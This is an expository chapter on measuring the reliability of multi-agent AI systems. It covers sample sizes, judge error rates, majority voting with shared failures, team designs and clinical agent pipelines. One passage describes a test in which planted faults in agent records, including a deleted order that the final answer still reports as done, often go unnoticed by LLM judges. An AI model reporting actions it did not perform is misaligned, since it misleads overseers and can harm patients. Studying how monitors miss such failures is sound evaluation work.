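The rule of three assumes independent runs, but many tests repeat a few cases because running a case again is easier than writing a new one. For example, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of voting among models, gave three models saved web pages about nine chemicals and asked each model for the official hazard statements ten times per chemical. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in its 90 runs.

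If those 90 tests were independent, they would put an upper bound of 3.3% on the failure rate. But if the model always gives the same result for the same chemical, the repeats add no information, and nine chemicals without a failure give an upper bound of 28%. Even that bound assumes the nine chemicals were a random sample, which they were not.

Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that the effective sample size for all three models together is between 9 and 267. Their upper estimate of GPT-5-mini's failure rate, which they calculated by a different method, rose from 3.6% to 33.5% when they counted each chemical once.

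Milletarì and Kundu give the general formula. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is:

Var = τ²/M + q/(N·M)

Here τ² measures how much the true success probabilities differ between tasks, and q measures the average random variation between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the term containing q. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, which would have been about right for 400 different tasks run once each.

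The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 τ-bench tasks. By the same formula, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of up to eight percentage points as an estimate of success on similar tasks. Small differences between models on that benchmark may not carry over to other customer service work.

A tester who wants to estimate a failure rate should therefore prioritize new cases over repeats. Some repeats are still necessary to measure consistency and find cases that fail only occasionally. Different cases can also depend on one another. If 500 test claims come from one storm, a gap in the weather archive for that night affects all of them.

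### The mix of cases in use

An operational profile describes the types of input a system will receive and how often each occurs. The failure rate in use is the average of the failure rates for each type, weighted by frequency. The same test results can therefore imply very different failure rates under different profiles.

In Tunctürk and colleagues' test, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made no mistakes in 20 runs on chemicals with a single hazard statement. On chemicals with two or more, it failed in 30 of 70 runs, or 43%.

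| Mix of chemicals | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% with one statement, 80% with several | 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 43% | 34% |
| 80% with one statement, 20% with several | 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 43% | 9% |

Tunctürk and colleagues assumed the mix in the upper row rather than measuring it. A company that handles mostly simple chemicals might see a quarter of that failure rate. The zero is also uncertain because the 20 runs covered only two chemicals.

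An organisation can estimate its profile from a usage log, but a short log leaves the mix of case types uncertain. Tunctürk and colleagues propose a range for each type's expected share. If m of M logged cases belong to the type, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s sets how much weight the assessor gives to prior uncertainty. If s is 2 and a tenth of the logged cases are difficult, a log of 30 cases gives a range of 9.4% to 15.6%, and a log of 3,000 gives 10.0% to 10.1%. The range reflects only uncertainty about the starting assumptions, so ordinary sampling error adds further uncertainty.

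Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, partly because agents may meet web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance. This objection is strong for a general assistant but weaker for an insurance claims system, because the insurer has years of past claims to sample from and controls which new claims the system may handle.

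A multi-agent system's profile has to describe the cases that enter the whole system rather than those that reach one agent. For example, a new intake model can change the mix of records the weather agent receives, even if customers send the same claims as before.

### Severe and rare failures

An assessor also needs to weight failures by severity. In Rabanser and colleagues' safety score, each task with a violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its most serious violation, and each task without one gets 0. The score is 1 minus the average weight across all tasks.

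A system that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks and one that commits grave violations in 1% would both score 0.99, though a hospital would not regard them as equally safe. The scores match because minor violations have a weight of 0.25 and grave ones a weight of 1, and 0.04 × 0.25 equals 0.01 × 1. The weights are also debatable. The judge's instructions rated the exposure of personal data as "high" severity, at 6 to 8 out of 10, but the formula counts scores up to 8 as medium.

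For these reasons, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average and recommend treating it as a hard limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further by keeping all metrics separate and requiring testers to set minimum results before the runs begin. Otherwise, a developer could choose the minimums after seeing which ones the system meets.

Serious failures are often rare, so ordinary samples tend to miss them. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 95% chance of not appearing in 500 runs. Aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting a claim to meet that target through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure.

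Testers can estimate the rate of a rare failure by testing a risky group of inputs more heavily than it occurs in use. Suppose one in 100 claims that a system processes contains an ambiguous date, and the system fails on 20 of 1,000 such claims in testing. Ambiguous dates then cause about 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 failures per claim, or one in 5,000. A random sample would need about 100,000 claims to contain 20 of these failures. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the one-in-100 figure, and it omits failures with causes that the tester didn't think of.

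A tester can also divide a rare failure into more common steps. Suppose the intake agent misreads 2% of dates, a misread date leads to a wrong recommendation in 30% of cases, and the handler misses 10% of those recommendations. The combined probability is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1, or six in 10,000, and a few hundred trials can give a rough estimate of each step's rate. But the tester must measure each step on the errors that get through the one before. If the errors that reach the handler are unusually plausible, a miss rate measured on obvious mistakes will be too low.

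Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest adapting accelerated testing, in which engineers put a product under extra stress so that it fails sooner. For an AI system, the stress may be a higher rate of use, hostile inputs or deliberately introduced errors. Engineers who test a bearing this way can often use a physical model to convert its life under heavy load into its life under normal load. No comparable conversion has been established for language model agents. A stress test or a search for failures can therefore prove that a serious failure is possible and help developers fix it, but can't show how often it will occur.

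### Errors in the grading

A count of failures depends on who or what identifies them, and even automated checks can be wrong. In τ-bench's airline tasks, software compares the final state of the airline's database with an answer key. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The models' measured accuracy and calibration then improved, partly because the wrong keys had penalised confident, correct answers.

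Where no mechanical check exists, testers often use an LLM judge, which can miss failures and raise false alarms. Because the judge can miss failures, a test with no flagged failures is weaker evidence of reliability. If a judge detects 77% of failures, as Cemri and colleagues' judge did, and flags none in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 / (0.77 × 3,000), or about one in 770. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,900 runs with no flagged failures.

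False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a system fails in 2% of cases and the judge detects 77% of failures but also flags 3% of correct results. It will flag about 4.5% of all results, and two-thirds of those flags will be wrong. A tester who knows both error rates can correct the total:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

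This gives (4.5% − 3%) / (77% − 3%), or about 2%.

The correction fails when the judge makes the same mistakes as the system it grades. A judge built on the same model as an agent may accept a false statement for the same reason that the agent produced it. The judge then detects a smaller share of that system's failures than of the failures used to measure its detection rate, so the corrected failure rate is too low. Using a judge from a different developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models trained on similar data can share errors.

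Comparing several judges can still miss errors they share. *AgentStripes* (2026), a method for rating how mature an AI agent is, compares ratings across repeated runs and judge models. It labels a rating experimental if agreement falls below 0.667 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This threshold catches erratic judges, but it would miss judges that all accept the same false answer, because they would agree perfectly.

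Testers therefore need human reference judgements, including for results that the judge passed. When failures are rare, a random sample may contain too few to estimate the judge's detection rate. If 1% of results are failures, a random sample of 500 will contain about five. Even if the judge detects all five, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. If it detects 60 out of 60, that lower bound rises to 95%. Testers can get enough failures by planting them, provided that the planted ones are as hard to spot as real ones.

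Human judgements also need checking. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied ratings of 2,611 interviews that an AI agent conducted for a company. Two reviewers who rated the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. That gap is larger than the agent's improvement between March and August 2026, estimated at 0.53 standard deviations after adjusting for reviewers. A change of reviewers had flattened the trend in the unadjusted scores. Evaluators can detect such differences by having at least two people rate some of the same cases.

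### What a checkable claim contains

Pan, Hong and Xie hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, the conditions of use and documented evidence. For the food claims, a complete version might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System | Four agents with named model versions, instructions, tools and permissions, plus the handler's review |
| Failure | The insurer rejects a valid claim |
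| Conditions and mix | Claims of up to 500 dollars, in the proportions of the past two years |
| Limit set in advance | At most one wrong rejection in 1,000 valid claims |
| Evidence | 3,000 different valid claims, drawn at random and run once each, with no failures and no runs left out |
| Grading | Two people checked each decision against the customer's documents and found all 60 planted errors |
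| Result | The rate is below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
| Expiry | Any change to the system, or a marked change in the mix of claims |

Excluding runs can change measured reliability. Tunctürk and colleagues reported excluding three of their 270 calls because a model provider's service was unavailable. An outage would still affect an insurer's customers, so the insurer's reliability claim should count each interrupted case as a failure unless the system recovers or passes it to a person.

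This claim covers only wrong rejections. Overpayments and leaks of customer data need their own definitions and limits, and 3,000 runs without a wrong rejection are evidence about leaks only if someone also checked every record for them. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend documenting every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it affects. In a chain of agents, those parts include every agent that receives the changed output.

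## Do more agents make a system more reliable?

Engineers often guard against failure by giving several components the same job, which they call redundancy. The insurer in the food claim could do this at intake, where a customer can lose her claim because of one misread date. Three intake agents would each read her message, and the system would use the date that at least two of them report.

Suppose each agent gets the date wrong on 10% of claims and their failures are independent. The vote fails if exactly two agents fail or if all three do. With p as one agent's failure probability, the probability that the vote fails is:

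3p²(1 − p) + p³

The 3 is the number of possible pairs of failing agents. With p = 0.1, the result is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%. Five agents would bring it below 1%.

This formula treats any two failures as a wrong majority, which is correct when the only answers are "covered" and "not covered". Two agents that misread a date may report different dates, and the system can then refer the claim to a person. Voting helps only if each agent is right more often than wrong. If each fails on 60% of claims, the vote fails on about 65%.

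### Shared causes and faulty votes

Three agents built on one model may all misread the same date format. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several components fail at once for one shared reason. To allow for it, Tunctürk and colleagues use the beta-factor method from industrial safety, which splits each agent's failures into a shared part and a separate part. If γ is the fraction with a shared cause, then:

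c = γp (probability of the shared failure)

r = (p − c) / (1 − c) (probability that an agent fails separately)

The vote fails if the shared failure occurs, or if it doesn't and at least two agents fail separately:

F = c + (1 − c)·(3r² − 2r³)

The last bracket is the first formula in shorter form. The voting step can also fail, for instance by treating "12 March" and "12/3" as different answers. If it does so with probability v, the system fails with probability:

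v + (1 − v)·F

With p = 0.1 and half of the failures shared, c is 0.05, r is about 0.053 and the system's failure rate F is 5.8%. If the voting step also fails 5% of the time, the total rises to 10.5%, which is higher than a single agent's 10%.

| | One agent, no vote | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, perfect vote | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Half of the failures shared, perfect vote | 10% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
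| Half of the failures shared, vote fails 5% of the time | 10% | 10.5% | 9.9% |

Adding more agents can't bring the failure rate in the middle row below 5%, because the shared cause makes every agent fail. In the bottom row, three agents would be more reliable than one only if the voting step failed less than about 4.5% of the time.

Failures can also coincide because some cases are hard for every agent. Suppose an agent misreads 2% of typed dates and 82% of handwritten ones, and a tenth of claims are handwritten. It fails on 10% of claims overall. Even if three such agents read each claim independently, a majority vote only lowers the overall failure rate to 9.3%, because it cuts failures on typed claims to 0.1% but raises them on handwritten claims to 91%.

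### How often do models make the same mistakes?

An organisation might try to avoid shared failures by buying models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are, using answers from more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

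Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different developers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using models from different companies is therefore weak evidence that the agents fail independently.

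These percentages don't show how often a vote would fail, because they leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question. Random choice is also a low baseline, since some wrong options look plausible to any reader.

Another way to express shared error is the effective number of agents. If N agents make errors with variance σ² and each pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. An average of independent agents has variance σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be as informative as the group:

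N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents (10/7.3). Adding more agents at the same correlation can't raise that number above about 1.43 (1/0.7).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found this correlation in a simulated market. Ten copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B bought shares in the answers they believed, and the price combined their views. The market was right on 67.6% of questions and a single copy on 70.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy barely changed between 5 and 40 agents, and the effective number of agents stayed below 1.5.

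Instead of asking for forecasts, each question offered one true and one false answer from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers acknowledge that this may have raised the correlation. Seeing the same market price doesn't explain most of the correlation, because copies of one model still had an average correlation of 0.68 when they answered without a market. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

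Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns to favour answers that raters preferred. They compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this stage. In the larger Tulu 3 model, the correlation between copies' mistakes rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. In the market, giving Llama agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy.

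### Which differences between models matter?

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a kind of difference that predicts fewer shared errors. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers in two ways. One measure was how far the answers differed in meaning. The other relied on compression software, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed lengths of two answers and C(xy) is the length when the software compresses them together, the distance is:

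[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / [the larger of C(x) and C(y)]

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. A lower distance means the answers share more patterns. Texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters, so the researchers corrected for this with scrambled copies of the answers.

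They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks, beyond what the other models' mistakes on those questions would predict. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected. Pairs with the most similar compression patterns scored 0.167, and the most different pairs scored 0.086. How much the pairs differed in meaning had almost no effect, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. Models that express different ideas on open questions may therefore still make the same mistakes.

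The compression measure is only a rough guide to shared error. After controls for accuracy and meaning, their rank correlation averaged −0.22. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but on six the uncertainty range included zero. Another limitation is that the models answered alone, without the tools and messages that agents use.

A developer can measure shared failure more directly by running candidate agents on the same cases. Two agents that each fail on 100 of 1,000 claims would both fail on about ten claims if their failures were independent. If half of their failures had a shared cause, they would both fail on about 53.

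### Three models and nine chemicals

Tunctürk and colleagues tested majority voting in one step of a pipeline that looks up chemical hazards. One agent finds the European Chemicals Agency's page on a chemical, another saves it as images, and a third reads the hazard statements from the images. The researchers replaced the third agent with three that did the same job, built on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The system kept each statement that a majority reported, so if two models each missed a different statement, the vote could still recover both.

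The experiment tested only how well the models read pages saved in advance. All three models read the same page, so if an earlier agent had fetched the wrong one, their vote could not have corrected the mistake.

The researchers used the ten runs per chemical to calculate a range of failure rates for each model. They entered these ranges into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links events by their probabilities, to calculate how often the vote should fail if errors were independent and the voting step failed once in 1,000 cases. They also estimated a range of failure rates directly from the voted results. All the ranges assume that 80% of the chemicals in use have several hazard statements.

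| | Failures observed | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from the voted results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The calculated vote does much better than Qwen and Gemini but not better than GPT-5-mini, because the two weaker models can outvote the stronger one. On chemicals with several statements, Gemini failed in 10% of runs and Qwen in 43%. If those failures were independent, both models would fail together in about 4.3% of runs, whatever GPT-5-mini answered.

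In practice, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. In the remaining case, which concerned acetone, a server error prevented Gemini from answering, so the voting rule required the other two models to agree. Qwen had missed a statement that GPT-5-mini reported correctly, so the system dropped it. The calculation had not included this fallback rule. Gemini's service failed on two other runs without causing an error, because both remaining models were right.

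The good result was also partly luck. All seven of Gemini's failures were on one chemical, and Qwen's 30 were on three others. If Gemini's chemical had been one of Qwen's three, the vote would have failed in about seven more runs. Seven chemicals have several statements, so a chemical picked at random from them would have only a four in seven chance of not being one of Qwen's three.

The nine chemicals are too few to rank the designs. The ranges in the table leave out ordinary sampling error and count repeated runs as new cases. With each chemical counted once, the range is 4.8% to 40.7% for the calculated vote and 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini alone, which overlap too much to tell which is more reliable.

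When the researchers instead assumed that the voting step fails 5% of the time, the calculated range rose to 8.3–10.8%, which removes most of the advantage over Gemini alone. Shared causes of failure appeared to matter little, adding at most about one percentage point. But the formula covers only causes that make all three models fail at once, and it caps their probability at the failure rate of the best model. It can't represent Gemini and Qwen failing on the same page while GPT-5-mini succeeds, which is the overlap that would have hurt this system most.

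Tunctürk and colleagues advise developers to compare a redundant system with its best single agent rather than the average one. That is the right comparison if the developer knows which agent is best. An organisation may not know this before testing, and a vote then protects it from relying on a weaker agent, such as Qwen.

### When teams beat a single agent

Most multi-agent systems divide a job instead of repeating it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four designs for teams:

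- Independent: three agents work separately, and the system combines their outputs at the end.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three workers and checks what they return.
- Decentralised: three agents debate over several rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also message one another.

The researchers ran these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every design had the same tools, instructions and total token allowance. The table gives average success rates on the four original benchmarks.

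| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work, such as email and calendars | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

The researchers attribute the difference between finance and crafting to whether the work can be split. In finance, one agent can examine a company's revenue while others look at its costs and competitors. In crafting, each action changes the materials available for the next, so an agent needs to know exactly what has been done so far. When several agents share such a task, they have to pass this information in messages, which compress or omit parts of it.

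The fixed token budget also affected the results. A centralised team averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and had to spread the same number of tokens over them. The experiment therefore shows how to spend a fixed budget, and an insurer that gives each of three agents a full budget might get better results than these teams did, but would pay more.

Mixing models didn't reliably help either, and it can lower performance if it brings in weaker agents. In 13 combinations tested on web research, centralised teams that mixed a strong model with another scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed debating teams scored two points higher.

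The study proposes that extra agents bring diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, since a good agent leaves less to improve, but the evidence is weaker than the precise threshold suggests. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, but only six benchmarks. Two have just 20 tasks each, so individual success rates on them are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. In the most direct test, the tendency for extra agents to help less where the single agent scores higher isn't statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related.

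Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted an equation that picked the best design for 87% of combinations held out from the fitting. For web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid design would be best, but that design was best for none of them. Each model still gained from its best team, with GPT-5.2 rising from 45% to 48% and the two Gemini models from about 35% to about 50%. A developer with a new model should rerun the comparison rather than rely on the equation.

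### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The study's error amplification figures are easy to misread. An earlier version, with 180 combinations and four benchmarks, defined error amplification as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. It reported factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones.

Those numbers can't be ratios of failed tasks. The single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed at every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. The published success rates give a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams, 1.01 for centralised teams and 0.98 for decentralised ones.

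The current version attributes 17.2 and 4.4 to an analysis of the text in the agents' work records, and it defines a separate measure for failed tasks. It also reports that factual error rates fell by an average of 22.7% in the three designs where agents check or debate one another's work and rose by 4.6% in independent teams.

The statistical evidence for the factors has also weakened. In the earlier version, error amplification did significantly more harm on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007). With six benchmarks, that effect is no longer significant (p = 0.33), although a link between error amplification and the single-agent score remains.

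The current text supports the claim that errors multiplied more in the working records of independent teams than in those of centralised teams, but not the claims that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent or that an orchestrator reduces failed tasks to a quarter.

### What another agent has to contribute

Teams can succeed where a single agent usually fails, as they did on the financial tasks. Dividing the work let each agent concentrate on one part, and the orchestrator then compared the parts. Between 16% and 25% of single-agent results omitted facts that the agent had already established, compared with 8.3% of results from centralised teams. Dividing work among agents can also be worthwhile when it doesn't improve accuracy, for example because an organisation can then give each agent only the permissions it needs.

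Checking is most useful when the checker can do something the first agent couldn't. A program that recalculates a total isn't prone to the same errors as a language model. An agent that runs code against tests finds out whether the code passes, which rereading can't establish. But a second agent that uses the same model to read the first one's summary may repeat its mistake, so the organisation may pay for another agent without learning anything new.

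Disagreement between agents is also useful, since the system can send disputed cases to a person instead of letting the majority decide. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The earlier figures, with three agents that each fail 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, show what it could achieve:

| | Wrong after a majority vote | Wrong if a person decides all disputed cases correctly | Cases sent to the person |
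|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27% |
| Half of the failures shared | 5.8% | 5.0% | 14% |

If agents make errors independently, referring their disagreements to a person removes nearly all the remaining errors, though the person must review more than a quarter of the cases. If their errors have shared causes, most errors are unanimous, so they are not referred. The person also has half as many cases to review, which might look like an improvement to a manager who counts only referrals.

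For the insurer, a different source of evidence would probably improve reliability more than two extra readers. An agent could look up the customer's address in the electricity company's record of power cuts. If that record shows a cut on 12 March and none on 21 March, it contradicts the intake record even if every intake agent misread the message in the same way. The outage record may have gaps, but they are unlikely to affect the same claims as the misread dates.

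## What do these failures cost in medicine?

Hospitals divide a patient's care among doctors, nurses and pharmacists who check one another's work, and most medical multi-agent systems imitate that arrangement. When such a system fails, a patient may receive a harmful drug or miss a treatment she needs. Nobody knows yet how often this would happen in practice. Ardic (2026) reviewed the field in *Clinical AI agents* and found mainly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual frameworks, with relatively few studies that followed patients through routine care.

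### What is in use and what is only on a benchmark

Many published systems, such as MedAgents, are panels of simulated specialists that discuss a case. Developers have tested them mostly on exam questions, research abstracts and medical images. A diagnostic orchestrator instead selects questions to ask and tests to order before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft has tested one on published case reports.

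Pipelines are closer to routine use in hospitals. The University of Oxford and Microsoft built one, TrustedMDT, for the meetings at which specialists plan cancer treatment. One agent summarises the patient's records, another works out how far the cancer has advanced, and a third proposes a treatment. According to MPost's *Oxford Pilots TrustedMDT* (2026), the pilot uses anonymised cases and then simulated meetings, so the agents' advice doesn't yet affect anyone's treatment.

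Some products do reach patients. Hippocratic AI (2026), which sells voice agents for patient calls, launched teams of these agents in August 2026, with a supervising program that decides which agent contacts which patient. By its own count, the company has had more than 250 million patient interactions, but these took place before it launched the teams.

Headlines can present a simulation as a working product. Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital, which has 14 doctor agents and four nurse agents, is still a simulation with virtual patients, as ITC.ua's *Китай запустив першу у світі ШІ‑лікарню, яка працює повністю автономно* explains, but the article's headline announces a fully autonomous AI hospital in China.

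### One false allergy, four agents

Suppose a woman with a chest infection tells her doctor that penicillin once gave her hives and made it hard to breathe. She says an earlier doctor wanted to rule out an allergy, but she never had the test. Four agents handle her visit, and then the doctor signs the prescription.

| Agent | What happens | Who could notice | Harm if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
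| Scribe | It writes "penicillin allergy ruled out" in the visit note | The doctor, who heard her, or the patient, if someone reads the note back to her | None yet, but the note is now wrong |
| Records | It deletes "possible penicillin allergy" from her file | Software that refuses to delete an allergy without a test result | Every later prescriber loses the warning |
| Prescribing | It drafts a prescription for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin | The doctor, if she remembers the conversation | The patient is one signature away from a drug that could kill her |
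| Checking | It compares the drug with the file and reports "no allergy conflict" | A pharmacist who asks the patient instead of relying on the file | The doctor signs with false reassurance, and the patient takes the drug |

As with the food claim, the later agents work correctly from a wrong record. By the last step, the note, the file and the check are consistent, so only the patient's account or an older copy of the file can expose the mistake. The patient might not catch it if she doesn't know that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

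Tests give some support for each step. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in three AI scribes already in use, found that mistakes about allergies and medication were the largest group, with about 47 distinct errors in 33 consultations. One scribe recorded nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. None of the scribes had access to a patient file, so the census does not show what a scribe would do if the file contradicted the conversation.

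*StackPlanner* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes a case much like the second and third steps. A parent asks whether a child who may be allergic to penicillin can take amoxicillin. The system's memory contains the entry "allergy ruled out" without details, and the system answers with a firm yes. The paper recommends storing the source, date and confidence level of every critical entry.

Even when a patient's file is correct, the prescribing agent can overlook it. In *RxEval* (2026), a benchmark of medication choices, two Gemini models selected a drug from the patient's allergy list in 137 cases. Repeating the list at the end of the prompt removed the error in 117 of them. This simple fix would not help the woman in the example, because her list is wrong.

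Checking the final answer can also miss a dangerous action. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted single faults, such as a tenfold dose, in correct records of an agent's work. In 60 records, the fault was looking up or changing the wrong patient's file, and the final answer stayed the same in half of them. In another 60, the researchers deleted a required action, such as an order, although the answer still reported it as done. The answer stayed the same in 72% of these records. A reviewer therefore has to compare the answer with what the agents entered in the hospital's system.

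A rule to treat every doubtful allergy as real would cause a different kind of harm. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which presents a dataset of hospital discharge summaries, points out that recorded penicillin allergies are often inaccurate. Patients labelled as allergic to penicillin have more antibiotic-resistant infections, partly because doctors give them alternatives that act on a wider range of bacteria. This harm develops slowly, and people may never connect it with the label.

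### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful tests, and one checks the output for mistakes. Because a single model plays every role, the five doctors are likely to share its blind spots.

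The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. If the panel requests a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. A third model grades the diagnosis.

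| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3, combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel's fourfold lead over physicians is weak evidence of how it would compare with them in ordinary care. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines or other outside help so that they couldn't look up the published cases. The comparison with o3 alone is more informative about the panel. Without a budget limit, the panel cost 40% less than o3 alone and was 3.3 points more accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser.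 The panel asked him about it and reached the diagnosis for $795, while o3 alone spent $3,431 and got it wrong. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel than o3 did.

None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. That rate matters greatly in a clinic. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, and a system correctly flags 85% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It will raise about 58 alarms, of which about 50 will be false, and each false alarm will lead to scans or biopsies.

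The format also leaves out false records. The gatekeeper's answers are meant to fit the true diagnosis, but a hospital file may contain another patient's test result or be missing an allergy that someone deleted.

### Teams compared with single models

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested agent teams, single language models and conventional machine-learning methods on the same medical tasks. For prediction tasks, the scores below give the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so guessing scores 50%.

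| Task | Best team | Best single language model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 85.3% | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| Questions about pathology images | 75.9% | 74.5% | 91.4% |
| Predicting death in hospital | 82.9% | 86.0% | 94.3% |
| Predicting readmission within 30 days | 68.9% | 73.9% | 82.5% |

Each score comes from 200 questions or patients, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. The teams were also at a disadvantage in the two prediction tasks, because they ran mainly on DeepSeek-V3, which was not the best single model for either task. The team still predicted deaths in hospital better than DeepSeek-V3 alone, which scored 76.9%. Even so, a hospital would predict deaths better with a conventional method.

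Teams had a clearer lead in analysing hospital data. On one set of 12 modelling tasks, the best team completed five correctly, while the single model completed only one. But the teams could run their code and the single model only wrote it, so their advantage may come from the tools.

Dividing work can also protect accuracy under heavy load. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* compared a single agent handling a whole batch of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks with an orchestrator that gave each task to a separate worker. As batches grew from 5 to 80 tasks, the single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6%, while the multi-agent system's fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. At 80 tasks, about a third of the multi-agent system's results were still wrong.

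A hospital that buys the best component for each step may still end up with a poor system. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) used records of real patients with one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. They used 1,190 patients to find the best model for ordering tests, the best for reading laboratory values and the best for diagnosis. They then combined the three and tested the team on another 1,190 patients. It named the right disease in 67.7% of cases, which beat only two of the 25 other teams. The best team scored 77.4% and the best single agent 75.6%.

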